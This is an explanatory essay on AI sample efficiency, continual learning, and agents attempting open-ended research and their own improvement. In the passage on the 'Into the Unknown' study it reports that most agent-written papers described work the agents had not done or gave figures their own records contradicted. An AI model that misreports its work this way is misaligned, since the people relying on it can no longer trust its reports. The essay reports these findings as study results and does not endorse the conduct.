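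Reed raises a different problem, which even a perfectly efficient learner would face. People get good at things through practice, and most tasks leave no record that a model could practise on. The web is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Software is an exception because the code itself is the work. He thinks simulation can't provide the missing practice for other tasks, partly because nobody knows what customers or opponents will do until they do it. He concludes that systems will become superhuman at most work only through slow, expensive use in the real world.

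Reed is right that even an efficient learner can't extract lessons from records that don't exist. But efficiency affects how long real-world practice takes. Suppose a negotiator gets one useful lesson a month. A learner that needs ten lessons would take ten months, while one that needs 10,000 would take more than 800 years. A company could instead run 1,000 copies of the slower learner in separate negotiations and collect 10,000 lessons in ten months, provided it could find enough negotiations and combine what the copies learned.

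### Learning after training ends

Combining those lessons is a problem of continual learning, which means improving with experience while keeping useful earlier knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes one step of it as

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is everything the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is the new experience. U is the procedure that turns these into updated parameters θ′ and an updated store s′. Today's agents mostly update s and leave θ unchanged.

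Developers have a good reason for this. Researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on a new task could overwrite what it had learned from earlier ones, because the old and new tasks use the same parameters. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. So although Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, he doesn't think a large amount of computation in advance can replace learning on the job.

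Developers have several partial substitutes:

| Method | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Keeps the full record of past work in the model's input | A year of work doesn't fit |
| Notes | Has the model write down lessons for later | Loses whatever the model didn't think to record |
| Retrieval | Searches stored documents and adds the relevant ones to the input | Misses documents that the search doesn't recognise as relevant |
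| Further training | Changes the parameters | Can cause forgetting, and costs money for each customer |

Some recent models accept about a million tokens of input. An agent that reads and writes 400,000 tokens a day would fill that space in two and a half days and process 100 million tokens in a year of 250 working days. Notes and retrieval can handle the rounding rule in the billing module, because it fits in one sentence. They are probably worse at preserving an experienced engineer's sense of where a fault is likely to be, which is hard to put into words.

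Further training is better for some kinds of knowledge. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology for teaching a model about recent events. A second model turns the new facts into artificial news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the first model trains on them. In a test on fictional events from 2030 to 2035, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly with Synapse and 54% with an alternative method. The gain was especially large on questions that required linking several events. Retrieval still worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. Synapse is also an example of substitution, because it uses computation to make a lot of practice material from a few facts.

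DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a method Google researchers have proposed for alternating between working and learning. While "awake", the model keeps new information in short-term memory. During "sleep", it transfers that information to newly added modules, leaving the old parameters unchanged, and then practises on material it generates.

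### Does experience help agents?

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested what current agents gain from keeping their experience. They gave five agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic at different sites, and allowed 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems, while another started each problem afresh.

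A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues gave agents relevant lessons from earlier problems, shuffled lessons, or no lessons. Relevant lessons changed how the agents began and searched, but didn't consistently improve the final result.

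These results support the substitution view for short problems, because copies without experience made up nearly all the difference by working longer. But half an hour is very short compared with a year of maintenance. If rediscovering a lesson takes a week, starting afresh on every task would require far more extra work. The team ran most of the comparisons only once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

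*Continual Learning Exam* tests work closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in one role, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The agents could keep notes and skills but not change their parameters. Even with feedback and a second try after a failure, the best performer, Claude Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the sequences.

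An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next, so an early failure also costs it the later ones. If the chance of passing were the same every time, a 23.3% chance of passing all five would mean

0.233^(1/5) ≈ 0.75

for each assignment, and the agent would pass about 45% of all assignments. That is close to the actual 47.7%. Opus 5 therefore seems to pass roughly three-quarters of the assignments it reaches. The totals don't show whether it gets better with experience, because later assignments may also be harder.

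### Attempts at open-ended research

Research is a harder test, since an agent has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no model could have read the answers. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was prepared for. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for experiments on graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

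The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws during the project, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

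Both agents stopped exploring early and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped them. A developer could instead run hundreds of agents and choose the best paper, but that needs a good judge. The agents' internal AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so its rejections don't show whether it would recognise a good one.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways. The evidence still covers only two research questions. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

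A larger study later tested newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists for 15 follow-ups to their own published or recent papers, and for the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted every one. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check on integrity, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. (Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant misrepresentation of this kind.)

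GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models may be getting more reliable. But Astra was also the judge and could have favoured its own work. No paper passed overall, but a paper failed if it missed even one condition, so this result doesn't measure how close the best papers came.

In both studies, people chose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but not a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty. Even high novelty ratings would have been weak evidence of good ideas. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in an earlier study judged a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared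 once experts carried the ideas out.

The recent proofs of open problems are the best evidence on the other side, because they show that a model can produce new knowledge with far less sample efficiency than a person. But mathematicians had already posed those questions, and a proof checker could verify many of the answers. Models have done much worse when they had to choose the question or decide what evidence would answer it.

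### Using inefficient systems to find efficient ones

According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle jobs they can't train AI for in advance by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers discover how AI can learn from less data. If this worked, Bouchard could be right that general intelligence requires efficient learning but wrong about how long it will take to achieve.

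A system doesn't need to learn efficiently to find an efficient learning method. Evolution is an extremely slow search, but it produced people, who learn efficiently. A search like this needs many trials and a way to tell which candidates are better.

One part of the problem is easy to score, because software can judge each candidate method much as Mandal and colleagues judged q0, by how well a model trained on a small, fixed amount of text predicts other text. Agents could run thousands of these experiments without choosing an original question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving known scores. If it depends mostly on improving known scores, their agents' failures matter less for this plan.

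As with q0, though, a saving on a small training set may not hold at full scale or help a system learn a job. Reed doubts that researchers isolated in a data centre could judge a continual-learning method at all without testing it on a wide range of real problems. *Continual Learning Exam* supplies some realistic problems, but a method tuned to pass it might not help elsewhere.

Experiments in self-improvement by AI models have so far had modest results. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own parameters without ordinary training. In its best session, accuracy on new mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model undid its edits in five of eight sessions, and each session started from the original parameters, so the gains did not accumulate. No independent team appears to have repeated the result.

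Evidence from inside OpenAI is more encouraging for the plan. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and 29% of those that involved building the environments in which models train and take tests, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The low rate for building environments is a serious weakness for a plan that depends on giving systems new things to practise.

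Suppose a researcher's whole week consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents took over 46% of the work at no cost in the researcher's time. The researcher could then produce

1 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.85

times as much. Checking the agents' work would reduce this, and a tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over 90% of the work. In his newsletter, Interconnects AI, Lambert predicts "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to their own development but adding more agents and compute brings more and more friction and repetition.

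People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers said people came up with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.
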